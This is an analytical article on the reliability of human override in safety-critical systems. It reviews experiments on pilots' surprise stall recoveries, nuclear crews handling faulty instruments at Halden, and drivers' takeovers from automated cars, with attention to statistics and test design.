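In the announced version, the instructor told pilots that they would stall on crossing a landmark after three minutes. For the unannounced version, the researchers deceived the pilots by telling them that the second part of the session would be about spatial disorientation, the false sensations of movement that can mislead people in flight. They had even included questions about it in the questionnaire before the experiment. The pilots were to climb when they reached a landmark and pay attention to how the pitch felt.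 Just before they got there, the experimenter asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale displayed next to the throttle levers. The stall began as they looked away from the flight instruments.

The deception worked, as all 20 pilots said afterwards that they had not expected an upset at the landmark. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, against 1.4 for the announced stall. Startle was also higher in the unannounced stall, but only at 4.3 against 1.2, and anxiety did not differ significantly. The researchers collected these ratings only after both stalls, because asking about surprise after the first would have alerted the pilots to the second. Skin conductance rose more in the unannounced stall, while heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both.

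Landman and colleagues scored each recovery from the simulator's data against four criteria based on the FAA's stall procedure:

| | Announced stall | Unannounced stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the autothrottle at least 2 seconds before moving the main controls | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began with pitch-down control, before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
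| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Mean time to first control input | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |

All five differences are statistically significant. No pilot met more criteria in the unannounced stall than in the announced one. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because these pilots had practised the recovery in the same session, and half of them had just flown the identical stall with a warning. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task ahead and had to switch.

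All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls, though 20 successes out of 20 only establish with 95% confidence that the true recovery rate is above about 86%. None came close to a critical safety limit, and they lost an average of 1,508 feet of altitude in the announced stall and 1,693 feet in the unannounced one. However, the share of pilots whose first input was correct fell from 80% in the announced stall to 30% in the unannounced one. Override reliability therefore depends heavily on whether success means recovering or starting with the correct input.

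It would be a mistake to treat the procedural errors as harmless because nobody crashed.

A pilot who levels the wings before lowering the nose stays in the stall longer, which matters more at low altitude.

### Why the two extra seconds are hard to interpret

The pilots took twice as long to respond to the unannounced stall, but they were also looking at a sickness scale when it began. In the announced version, they could watch the airspeed and wait. They must have spent some of the extra 2.1 seconds looking back up and finding the right instrument, and the experiment can't separate this time from the delay caused by surprise. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the distraction probably influenced the timing and the other flight measurements.

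Looking down as the stall began may also have affected how pilots did on the four criteria. By the time the average surprised pilot touched the controls, the tailwind had taken away most of the 75 knots, and the simulated aircraft tended to drop a wing if the stall continued. One pilot who met all four criteria in the announced stall took about six seconds to respond to the unannounced one, then applied full nose-down and strong roll inputs together. He failed the second criterion, but he also faced a more developed stall. A third condition, in which pilots expected the stall but still had to look down as it began, would have shown how much of the decline came from distraction alone.

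The distraction is less of a problem for estimating override reliability. Pilots look away from their instruments on ordinary flights, and several participants called this distraction very realistic. The 4.12 seconds is a reasonable measurement of a distracted, surprised pilot, as long as the increase isn't attributed entirely to surprise.

The practice session was also short. Half the pilots failed the third criterion even when they knew the stall was coming, and the researchers could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would cope better with surprise.

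### A surprise stall close to the ground

In a larger experiment for the FAA, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues mainly compared computer models of how a Boeing 737 behaves in a stall (*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*). They also surprised the 45 airline pilots in the study with a similar stall during an approach to land. All the pilots held a 737 qualification and had just been briefed on the recovery procedure.

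The experimenters described the flight as a familiarisation exercise. Pilots followed an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington with the autopilot on, expecting to break off the landing at 480 feet and fly by hand. At 2,100 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up over five seconds and stalled the aircraft. All the pilots agreed afterwards that the event had surprised them, and 37 strongly agreed.

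All 45 pilots recovered from the stall, but only 10 followed the whole procedure correctly. Just 19 held the nose down until the stall warning stopped, which is the central step. One pilot who did it properly lost 610 feet and kept the bank angle under 15 degrees. Another raised the nose after applying full thrust, rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. His stall had begun about 1,950 feet above the ground, so he recovered at roughly 250 feet. He counts as a success by the crudest measure, whether the pilot recovered, but that measure gives an engineer very little information about the safety margin.

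This pilot said "get the nose down, get the nose down" during the recovery but failed to do it. He told the researchers afterwards that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it. In the terms of the nuclear method, he detected the problem, understood it and chose the right action, but failed to execute it. He would have received full marks on a test that asked him to name the correct response.

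Schroeder and colleagues had no control condition in which pilots flew the same approach and expected the stall, so the 10 out of 45 result doesn't show how much surprise contributed. Habit is another plausible explanation, because the procedure was new and pilots had spent years learning an older one that emphasised adding thrust and losing as little height as possible. The researchers concluded that airlines still had to undo that habit. In later stalls, after instruction and practice, the average pilot reached the desired standard, but these stalls were announced and differed from the surprise approach in several other ways.

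Pilots also lost more height, on average, with the computer model Boeing had built from flight-test data than with the simulator's original model, in which the aircraft rolled less during a stall. The researchers found no difference between models in how often pilots followed the procedure. A simulator whose stalls are milder than real ones can therefore make recoveries look safer even if pilots follow the procedure no more often.

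### Test pilots and airline pilots when no warning sounds

Experience with abnormal flight may help pilots most when a failure triggers no warning. Zheng and colleagues compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains. They faced wind shear and a jammed stabilizer, which both triggered warnings, and blocked pitot tubes, which made the airspeed readings unreliable without triggering a warning.

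With a warning, the groups responded at about the same speed. Test pilots took 3.96 seconds to apply full thrust in the wind shear and airline pilots took 4.05. For the stabilizer failure, the airline pilots were slightly faster, at 4.86 seconds against 5.54, but the difference was not significant. With the unannounced airspeed failure, test pilots took 23.38 seconds on average and airline pilots 42.63. (The paper's discussion states that test pilots were also significantly faster in the wind shear, which its own results contradict.)

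The times for the three events aren't directly comparable, because the airspeed failure was timed until the pilot had levelled the aircraft, which takes longer than pushing a lever or pressing a switch. But the test pilots and airline pilots had the same task, and the airline pilots took 19 seconds longer. If response times were normally distributed with the averages and spreads in the study, about 85% of the test pilots and about 3% of the airline pilots would have levelled off within a 30-second limit. These percentages are rough because each group had only eight people, but the choice of participants could determine whether a design passes.

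The test pilots also had more flying hours, averaging about 10,700 against 7,300, so the difference may not come from test flying alone. The 42.63 seconds may be optimistic for an ordinary flight, because the pilots all knew that some kind of failure was coming. The researchers had told them to deal with unexpected events using the alarms, the displays and the manual.

### How to keep a surprise trial surprising

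The two stall experiments that produced the most convincing surprise led pilots to think they were not being tested at the time. The FAA pilots believed they were on a familiarisation flight, and the Dutch pilots believed the stall exercises were over. Some Dutch pilots said this belief had taken them out of "performance mode".

A later Dutch experiment shows how easily the effect weakens. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, gave 40 airline pilots a dozen recovery exercises and then an unexpected stall. They tried to divert the pilots' attention with a false ground-proximity emergency just beforehand, and started the stall while pilots were adjusting the autopilot. But they had told pilots which scenarios were tests. Pilots rated their surprise at 61 on average on a 100-point scale, and two rated it below 20. The researchers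 knew the trial had barely surprised those two only because they had collected ratings.

The response times in the same experiment are not directly comparable because the researchers timed them from different events. In the announced stall before the training, they started the clock at the stick shaker, and pilots took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds to respond. In the surprise stall after the training, they started it at the gust of wind, and pilots took an average of about 2.4 seconds. The shaker in the announced stall came almost four seconds after the wind, and the pilots had instructions to wait for it. Timed from the wind, their responses would have taken about five seconds, longer than in the surprise stall.

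In 2026, Chen and colleagues, whose pilots flew eight scenarios in a row, called for more realistic ways of inducing surprise. These experiments also mostly leave out the fatigue that is part of real flying. For their 2017 experiment, Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who expected to be jet-lagged, and all the pilots tested by Zheng and colleagues said they were well rested.

Crews in real incidents are often less rested than volunteers in experiments. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* analyses 38,655 confidential reports to NASA from 2012 to 2022, of which 6.8% contained words related to startle or surprise. The odds that a report cited fatigue were 1.86 times as high in this group as in the rest, and loss of control was 2.4 times as common. Pilots choose which incidents to report and how to describe them, so these figures can't prove that fatigue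 makes surprised pilots perform worse. They are still a good reason to test whether it does, since an experiment with rested volunteers could easily underestimate the problem.

### Whether training can close the gap

If predictable training prepares pilots mainly for predictable emergencies, less predictable training might help. Much of the same Dutch team tested this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that most of them did not normally fly.

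Both groups of ten pilots practised 14 runs with engine and rudder failures. One group repeated the same failures in blocks and knew in advance what would go wrong and how to respond. For the other group, the researchers mixed the failures and varied their timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that there would be a malfunction.

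The main test combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to work out that slowing down would leave them unable to counter the uneven thrust. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight.

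With groups this small, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% for varied training and from 3% to 56% for predictable training, but the difference is still too large to attribute to chance. The varied group did not identify the failures significantly faster in this test, so the benefit seems to have come from understanding how the aircraft would behave. During practice, the predictable group had generally identified failures faster because its pilots knew what to expect. Judging the groups by their speed in practice would therefore have favored the one that did worse in the surprise test.

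In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low, a failure that neither group had practised. On average, the varied group identified it in 118 seconds and the predictable group in 136, not a significant difference. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots about uneven thrust without making them better at diagnosing failures in general.

That limit matters because airlines can't rehearse every failure. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that modern aircraft can be in too many states for checklists to cover them all. They want pilots to learn to adapt, but they note a gap in how researchers measure this ability during unexpected airline events. A manufacturer would struggle to justify a reliability figure based on this ability until researchers can measure it well.

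The 2023 experiment tested whether pilots who practise flying past stall warnings learn to ignore them, as some instructors worry. One group of 20 slowed the aircraft themselves and let the warnings build up before recovering. The other group started from a paused simulation, at the point where they had to recover, and acted as soon as it resumed. In the surprise stall, the groups' response times were nearly identical, at 2.36 and 2.49 seconds.

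The two training groups may have differed in how well they could interpret the warnings. At the end of the session, pilots had up to 20 seconds to judge whether each of six situations was a stall, with the airspeed display covered and no view outside. Four pilots who had trained from paused situations mistook the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast for a stall, while none of those who had watched stalls develop did so. Landman and colleagues describe the study as exploratory because they compared many measures. Across both groups, pilots correctly judged a false stick shaker in level flight 87% of the time. They knew that false warnings were possible and had nothing else to do, so the rate would probably be lower in a busy cockpit.

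Another approach is to train pilots' reaction to surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for the moments after an unexpected event and taught it to 40 KLM pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that the pilots collected information more effectively when they used the technique. Classroom teaching worked better when combined with simulator coaching.

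Neither this programme nor the 2018 experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. The 2018 pilots took the surprise test straight after practising, and NLR concluded that its technique would need more repetition to stay effective. An airline pilot may go years without a real emergency, so a manufacturer that relies on such training should test pilots again after months of normal flying, using a failure they have not rehearsed.

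## Nuclear control room crews with missing and misleading instruments

A pilot may have only seconds to deal with a stall, while a nuclear plant crew usually has several minutes, detailed written procedures and colleagues to consult, which might make its interventions much more reliable. In autumn 2006, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested how well such crews coped when some of their instruments failed. The results became the basis of the International HRA Empirical Study. Analysts use HRA, or human reliability analysis, to try to predict how often operators will fail at a given task.

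Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) describe the set-up in the first volume of *International HRA Empirical Study*, and Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011) give the main results in the second. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators came to Halden from the same plant, where they had worked for 21 years on average. The simulator modelled a similar reactor but had screens instead of the panels and alarm tiles these operators were used to, so they first trained on it for eight hours. Each crew then dealt with four accidents during a three-day stay. The crews did not know which accidents to expect, but they knew they were in an experiment, so the trials were less of a surprise than the unannounced stalls that pilots faced.

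### A tube rupture with and without radiation readings

In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water flows through the core at high pressure and then through thin tubes inside the steam generators. The tubes heat a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and can escape into the atmosphere.

The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it by closing its steam outlets and stopping its water supply. They then cool the reactor, lower its pressure to that of the damaged generator so the leak stops, and shut off the emergency injection pumps. If they take too long, the generator can fill with water, which may force a relief valve open or even break a steam line.

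In the basic scenario, radiation alarms came on almost immediately. In the complex one, a large steam line broke at nearly the same moment as the tube. The reactor shut down and the valves in the steam lines closed automatically, as they should after such a break. The experimenters also disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. The best remaining clue was the water level in one steam generator, which was rising faster than in the others.

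| | Basic scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for isolating the generator | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Average time | 16 min 10 s | 26 min 54 s |
| Fastest crew | 10 min 23 s | 19 min 59 s |
| Slowest crew | 21 min 52 s | 45 min 27 s |
| Crews counted as failing | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The slowest crew in the basic scenario lost time by correctly following a new procedure for small leaks, so its delay doesn't count as a failure. All 14 crews eventually isolated the right generator in both scenarios.

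The time limits were based on how quickly instructors expect a trained crew to work, and the failure rate depends heavily on them. If the complex scenario had kept the 20-minute limit, 13 crews would have failed, but with a 30-minute limit only three would have. The same behaviour therefore gives an override reliability of 7%, 50% or 79%, depending on the limit.

The time a crew takes to isolate the generator is also an imperfect measure of danger. One crew met the 25-minute limit, but by then the level had reached the top of the gauge's narrow range. Another exceeded the limit by more than a minute and a half, but the level was only 64%.

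Every crew was slower in the complex scenario, where readings were missing, but doing well in the basic scenario did not reliably predict doing well in the complex one. The two slowest crews in the basic scenario both met the limit in the complex one. The crew that took over 45 minutes in the complex scenario had needed only 14 with working instruments. Across all 14 crews, the rank correlation between the two times is about 0.4, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this small. A plant that used the basic scenario to pick its best crews would therefore learn little about how they would cope with the complex one.

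### Where the extra time went

Almost all the delay came before the crews started to isolate the generator. In the basic scenario, they switched to the tube rupture procedure about seven minutes after opening the general emergency procedure. In the complex scenario, this took almost 21 minutes. Isolation then took about five minutes in the basic scenario and six in the complex one.

The general procedure's step for finding a ruptured tube relies on radiation readings. In the basic scenario, this step led all 14 crews to the right procedure. In the complex scenario, the monitors showed no radiation, partly because the closed valves kept contaminated steam away from them. Lois and colleagues report that most crews, and perhaps all of them, didn't consider this. They took the lack of a reading as evidence that there was no leak.

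Some crews noticed the rising level but carried on because the procedure's conditions for "no rupture" were met. One crew attributed the level to a break in the water supply. Another spent several minutes discussing how the level could rise without radiation. Its reactor operator favoured the rupture procedure, while the supervisor favoured a different one. Six crews moved prematurely into the procedure for stopping the emergency injection pumps.

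Nine crews eventually switched to the rupture procedure without a written step telling them to. Their recovery from a situation the procedure did not fully cover is a good argument for having experienced people in the room. However, relying on their judgment makes performance less predictable. The time a crew needs to abandon a misleading procedure depends on who speaks up and whether the supervisor listens, which vary more than the time needed to close a valve.

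Once the crews knew what had happened, the complex scenario was no longer much harder. They took about seven minutes to cool the reactor in that scenario, compared with eight and a half in the basic one. One reason is that four crews in the basic scenario followed the instruction to release steam as fast as possible and set off an automatic protection system, which closed the steam lines. Three of them lost time because they did not immediately recognise what the automation had done. In the complex scenario the lines were already closed, so this could not happen.

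### A leaking valve that appeared closed

The most informative comparison came later in the complex scenario. To lower the reactor's pressure, the crews opened a relief valve and then closed it again. The experimenters made the valve stick slightly open, letting through about 6% of its normal flow. The display correctly showed the valve as open for seven crews but wrongly showed it as closed for the other seven. Both groups had five minutes to stop the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve, in the same line.

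All seven crews with the correct display gave the order in time, after an average of 50 seconds. None of the seven crews with the false display gave it in time. One took 5 minutes and 53 seconds, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never gave the order.

The physical task was the same and took a single command. The crews with the false display also had a written instruction that could have helped them, to check whether the reactor's pressure was rising. But the injection pumps were replacing the lost water, so the pressure was steady or rising slightly. The crews attributed the weak rise to the ongoing cooling. Two crews skipped the check. The crew that nearly met the limit was the only one whose pressure was falling, because the reactor operator had been adjusting it in a way the procedure did not provide for.

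The leaking water was also collecting in a relief tank, where it could be detected. But an alarm on that tank comes on whenever operators use the relief valve, and by this stage it had cleared, so the operators would have had to check the tank's temperature and level on their own initiative. After they stopped the injection pumps, as the procedure directed, the pressure began to fall and the leak became easier to see.

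The result is a poor measure of the operators' skill, though it is a strong warning about the instrument. Bye and colleagues say that the crews had no obvious reason to investigate the valve during the first five minutes. If the time budget starts at the first usable cue, most of these crews had no time budget. Two of the three that never closed the block valve still recognised that the reactor was losing water and moved to a suitable recovery procedure fairly quickly.

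A similar valve was central to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. In an analysis, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the difference between the valve's indicated and actual position among the key mismatches that the operators faced. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

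### Losing the water supply with faulty level readings

The other two Halden scenarios began with the loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. The crew tries to restore the supply. If the water level in the generators falls too low, the crew has to start "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves to let hot water and steam out of the reactor circuit while pumping cold water in.

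In the complex version, two of the three level readings had failed. The NRC's 2014 report on the lessons of the whole study describes crews that watched the level trends but didn't recognise that they were abnormal. The crews were absorbed in restoring the water supply, and the generators ran dry before they started bleed and feed. The NRC judged the failed readings to be a main cause. It did not blame a shortage of time, because a crew that recognised the condition had enough time to act. One step in the recovery procedure also reduced the time until the generators were empty.

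Every crew that missed this first deadline still started bleed and feed before the core would have been damaged. As the accident developed, new information appeared and the crews could correct themselves. Testers would have had to continue past the first deadline to see these recoveries, and to record more than whether the core survived to see how much of the safety margin the crews had used.

### What the prediction methods missed

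Thirteen teams of analysts tried to predict the crews' performance. Their methods varied, but most started from a description of the task and considered influences such as stress, training, available time and the clarity of the instruments. In one common type of method, the analyst takes a standard error probability and multiplies it by a factor for each influence. In another, the analyst describes plausible ways a crew might fail, and experts judge how likely each one is.

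The analysts did not see the crews' results before making their predictions, and the Halden staff evaluated the crews without seeing those predictions. The analysts worked from an information package and could ask questions, but they were at some disadvantage because they couldn't visit the plant or interview the operators, as they normally would.

Taken together, the predictions for the tube rupture scenarios reflected which actions were hardest. But Bye and colleagues found that many methods gave failure probabilities that were too low for the two hardest actions: closing the block valve when the display was wrong, and finding the ruptured tube without radiation readings. These were the two actions in which the crews had missing or misleading instruments, and accurate predictions would have been most useful there.

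One reason is that analysts often treated diagnosis as a single step at the start. One team used a method whose guidance is to assume that no further diagnosis is needed once the crew has opened the emergency procedures. But the crews at Halden had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they worked through the steps. Some other teams identified the right problems in their written analysis, then calculated a probability that barely reflected them.

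Predictions for a single action also differed by a factor of up to about 100, even after Bye and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest values. According to the NRC, no method was consistently pessimistic or optimistic. This is awkward for regulators, who sometimes use a supposedly cautious method to decide which risks they can ignore.

For the loss of water supply, many analysts' predictions were instead too pessimistic. They followed the standard practice of assuming that a crew that had missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second, but all the crews that missed the first deadline recovered.

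*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) followed up the Halden study with crews on a training simulator at an American plant, using five crew actions in three scenarios. At Halden, nearly every team of analysts had used a different method, so it was hard to tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people applying it. The American study had several teams use the same method, and their results still differed, so a calculated failure probability depends partly on who does the calculation.

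If override is very reliable in good conditions, most of the remaining risk can easily come from rare bad ones, such as a tube rupture with no radiation readings. Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that crews fail in 1 of every 1,000 ruptures when the instruments work and in half of ruptures when the radiation readings are missing, and that the readings are missing in 1 rupture out of 100. In every 1,000 ruptures, crews would then fail 5 times with the readings missing and about once with the instruments working.

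### Whether fourteen crews are enough

Fourteen crews are too few to establish a failure probability, as Lois and colleagues said themselves. As in aircraft certification tests, the absence of failures among so few crews is weak evidence. Most prediction methods give a failure probability of around 1 in 1,000 for the easier actions, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, there would be an 87% chance that all 14 crews succeeded.

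Because the sample was small, Bye and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation, which combines the results with a prior estimate. They started from a broad range of failure probabilities, from about 0.01% to 30%. After one failure in 14, the calculation gave an average failure probability of 5.9%. This average was sensitive to the starting range, so they compared the predictions with the result's upper and lower bounds, which were more stable. For actions with no failures, the bounds were so wide that nearly any prediction fitted. They gave more weight to a qualitative ranking of difficulty, which also reflected near misses and how the crews had struggled.

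The objection is much weaker when the results are bad. If a method had predicted a 10% chance of missing the leaking valve, the predicted chance of seven failures in seven attempts would have been one in ten million. The comparison between the two displays is also convincing, because if the display had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the group with the false display would be 1 in 3,432.

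It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. The crews came from one plant and shared its training and habits, and they worked on an unfamiliar simulator without their usual turbine operator. Testing more crews from the same plant would not fix this. By 2018, the Halden project had collected data from more than 60 crews in over 30 scenarios. That gives a much better picture of how crews get into difficulty, but it is still far too little data to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

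### Validating a new control room

In the United States, a company seeking approval for a new control room is expected to carry out an integrated system validation. Crews work through a range of scenarios on a realistic simulator of the finished design, and observers check whether the people, displays, procedures and equipment work together safely. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing these programmes, doesn't set a failure probability that the company must demonstrate, which is sensible given how few crews can take part.

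Under the guide, scenarios should include faults in sensors and control electronics, the loss of alarms or displays, accidents, and periods of high workload. However, a company could include each of these without combining them in a demanding way. For example, it might test a blank screen during normal operation, then an accident with every sensor working. The Halden crews had trouble because a plausible wrong reading came during an accident, when they were already busy with a procedure. A blank screen is easier to handle because the crew can see that it has failed.

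Alarm floods are easier to include because a serious accident usually produces one. Industrial standards often define a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. An operator who has to silence that many may stop reading them. Bye and colleagues mention a crew that did not notice that a reactor coolant pump had stopped, apparently because someone had acknowledged the alarm without checking what it was. A validation should therefore record whether the crew understood the important alarms, since the simulator logs only that someone pressed the button.

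Digital control rooms change this problem, but we can't fully tell how from the Halden study because it had no comparison group with conventional panels. Each gauge on a panel has a fixed place, so an operator may notice an odd reading while looking for something else, whereas on a screen the reading may be on a page that nobody has opened. In the basic tube rupture scenario, for example, crews had to call up a separate display to see which generator the radiation came from. Specialists working with the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, have argued for validating digital designs in several stages to find problems like this before the final test.

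The leaking valve's position sensor was faulty, so better screens would not have solved the problem. A digital system could help by comparing the valve's reported position with the temperature and level in the relief tank and warning the crew when they conflict. To test such a warning properly, engineers would have to simulate an accident with both the leak and the false position signal, then see whether the crew believes the warning or the display.

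## Drivers asked to take over again and again in simulators

The driver of an automated car has far less time to react than a control room crew, and may be reading a book when a problem arises. SAE International, an engineering body, classes conditionally automated driving as Level 3. At this level, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver may look away from the road but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road at all times.

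Researchers mostly study these takeovers in driving simulators, or sometimes on test tracks, because they can't send a distracted person towards a crash on a public road. The participant sits behind a steering wheel, facing a few large screens, and does another task while the simulated car drives itself. Then an alarm sounds, and something is blocking the lane. Recruiting and briefing a participant takes almost as much effort for one takeover as for ten, so each person often takes over many times. Researchers therefore have plenty of data on repeated interventions but very little on a driver's first unexpected takeover.

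### Nine takeovers in one session

Two papers from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands appear to describe the same experiment. In one of them, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. After a ten-minute practice drive, each driver took over nine times. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task with a blue box that moved around a screen. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, three beeps and a written message signalled the driver to take over. The car was then 7 seconds from the scene of a crash in its lane. The driver had to pull out to the left, pass the crash, move back and return control to the car.

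The nine runs combined three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of difficulty in the memory task. The researchers varied the order using a Latin square, so that each combination came up about equally often at each point in the session.

This design is good for comparing conditions because every driver experiences all of them. Heavier traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to a collision and feel less safe. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it didn't significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

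A 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment by Körber and others in which young drivers with no side task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The 0.94-second difference is almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a large effect. A phone conversation added only 0.18 seconds in light traffic.

The Latin square keeps comparisons like these fair, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice from the averages. In a made-up example, drivers take 4 seconds the first time and 2.5 seconds each of the next eight times, for an average of 2.67 seconds. Practice lowers the average equally at every traffic level, so the comparison between light and heavy traffic is sound. But 2.67 seconds is a poor estimate for a driver who has to take over once a year.

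No driver crashed in the Delft experiment's 513 takeovers, which came from only 57 people. Counting each person once, the true crash rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. That limit would fall to about 0.6% if all the takeovers were independent, but takeovers by the same driver are not. The 5% limit applies only to drivers who had just practised taking over, so none of the 513 takeovers was a driver's first.

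Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, left out 47 of the 513 takeovers. They dropped 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment. In the other 16, the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual. Leaving these out is reasonable in a study of what influences takeover time, but a study of override reliability should count it as a failure when a driver turns the wheel without switching to manual, because that driver isn't in control of the car. The early takeovers also suggest that some drivers were expecting the request.

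### How much time drivers need

The first Delft paper mainly concerns the takeover buffer, the part of the time budget that remains once the driver has made a deliberate input. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds braked more gently and were more satisfied with their performance than drivers with a short buffer. But every driver had the same 7-second budget, so those with the longer buffer had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. People who respond quickly might do better with any time budget. Researchers have to vary the budget to find out whether extra time itself helps.

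Liang and colleagues also asked drivers how much time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who responded more slowly wanted more time. The line that the researchers fitted to the answers gives 7.9 seconds for a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond and 10.4 seconds for one who takes 5, compared with the 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers.

They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. This matches drivers' preferences somewhat better than a fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. But it would give a driver expected to take 3.1 seconds less time (8.4 seconds) than one expected to take 2.9 seconds (9.25 seconds). No participant drove with the new rule, so its effect on safety is unknown.

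Drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning, so takeover times from experiments that give different amounts of warning aren't directly comparable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite earlier evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time.

### What practice changes

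Zhang and others (2019), whose meta-analysis of 129 studies is the source of the 2.72-second average, also found that drivers took over faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

Part of the improvement probably comes from learning where the controls are and what the alarm sounds like, which a car's owner would also learn in time. But participants also learn what is about to happen. In the Delft experiment, the right response was to pull out to the left and pass the crash, nine times in a row. After a few runs, drivers hardly needed to work out what was wrong or decide what to do. The later takeovers therefore resemble the announced stalls in the pilot experiments.

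Randomising the time of the request only partly solves this. A Delft driver didn't know whether the beeps would come after 31 seconds or 59, but after a few runs could be fairly sure that they would come within a minute. Liang and colleagues concede that learning or anticipation may have affected the results despite the random timing, the varied order and the practice drive. A practice drive reduces the improvement seen during the experiment because each driver's first takeover is left out of the results.

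Sun and colleagues tested many more takeovers per driver. Each of their 41 drivers took over 32 times in a session of about two hours, with one takeover every two and a half minutes of driving. The car approached roadworks at 100 km/h and gave 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' warning while the driver was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. For one analysis, the researchers used 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they said was about 57.3% of all the collisions. This implies about 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%.

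Extensive practice didn't make these takeovers safe, even though the drivers knew exactly what kind of hazard to expect. The contrast with Delft, where nobody crashed, is hard to interpret because some of Sun and colleagues' warnings gave only 4 seconds' notice, there was always other traffic, and the drivers were 23 years old on average, with less than four years' driving experience.

A breakdown of the collisions by takeover number would be informative. If most of them happened in the first few takeovers, the overall rate understates the danger to a new user. If they became more common towards the end, fatigue would be a more likely explanation. The order of conditions varied between drivers, so comparing early and late takeovers would be reasonably fair.

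Deliberate training can improve a takeover without making it faster. In *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Yao (2021) taught drivers to calm down when they heard the request, check the traffic around them and only then take control. After the training, drivers made smaller maximum steering movements and kept their lane slightly better. They generally maintained their performance for a week. Most of the evidence on pilot training covers a shorter period, but a week is short for a skill that a driver may seldom need.

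### Twenty quiet minutes before the request

In their review, Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or from long, uneventful monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Frequent takeovers may tire drivers, but they also break up the monotony, so an experiment with a request every minute or two can't show how a driver responds after an hour of uneventful automation.

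Alertness seems to matter even in short runs. In the Delft data, drivers' ratings of their alertness before the request were the strongest predictor of how soon they pressed the button for manual control. Their ratings of spare mental capacity predicted how soon they deliberately steered or braked better than alertness did. However, Liang and colleagues collected these ratings after each takeover, so drivers who had just handled one badly may have given lower ratings as a result.

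Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, made drivers wait much longer. Their 18 participants watched the road during 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, rated their sleepiness, and then waited a random two to four minutes more before the takeover request. A stationary vehicle was blocking the lane. Of the 33 takeovers the researchers could analyse, 16 ended in a collision.

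The average takeover time was about 3.1 seconds, only slightly longer than the average in the meta-analysis. A tester who looked only at this average would not know that nearly half the takeovers failed. It also leaves out seven trials with no recorded takeover time. If any of those drivers never responded, the average excludes the worst performances.

The long wait may not explain all these collisions. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that faced the same obstacle after a short period of automation, and they describe the situation as a demanding stress case, which may have been difficult for alert drivers too. They also lost 21 of the 54 planned takeovers to technical faults.

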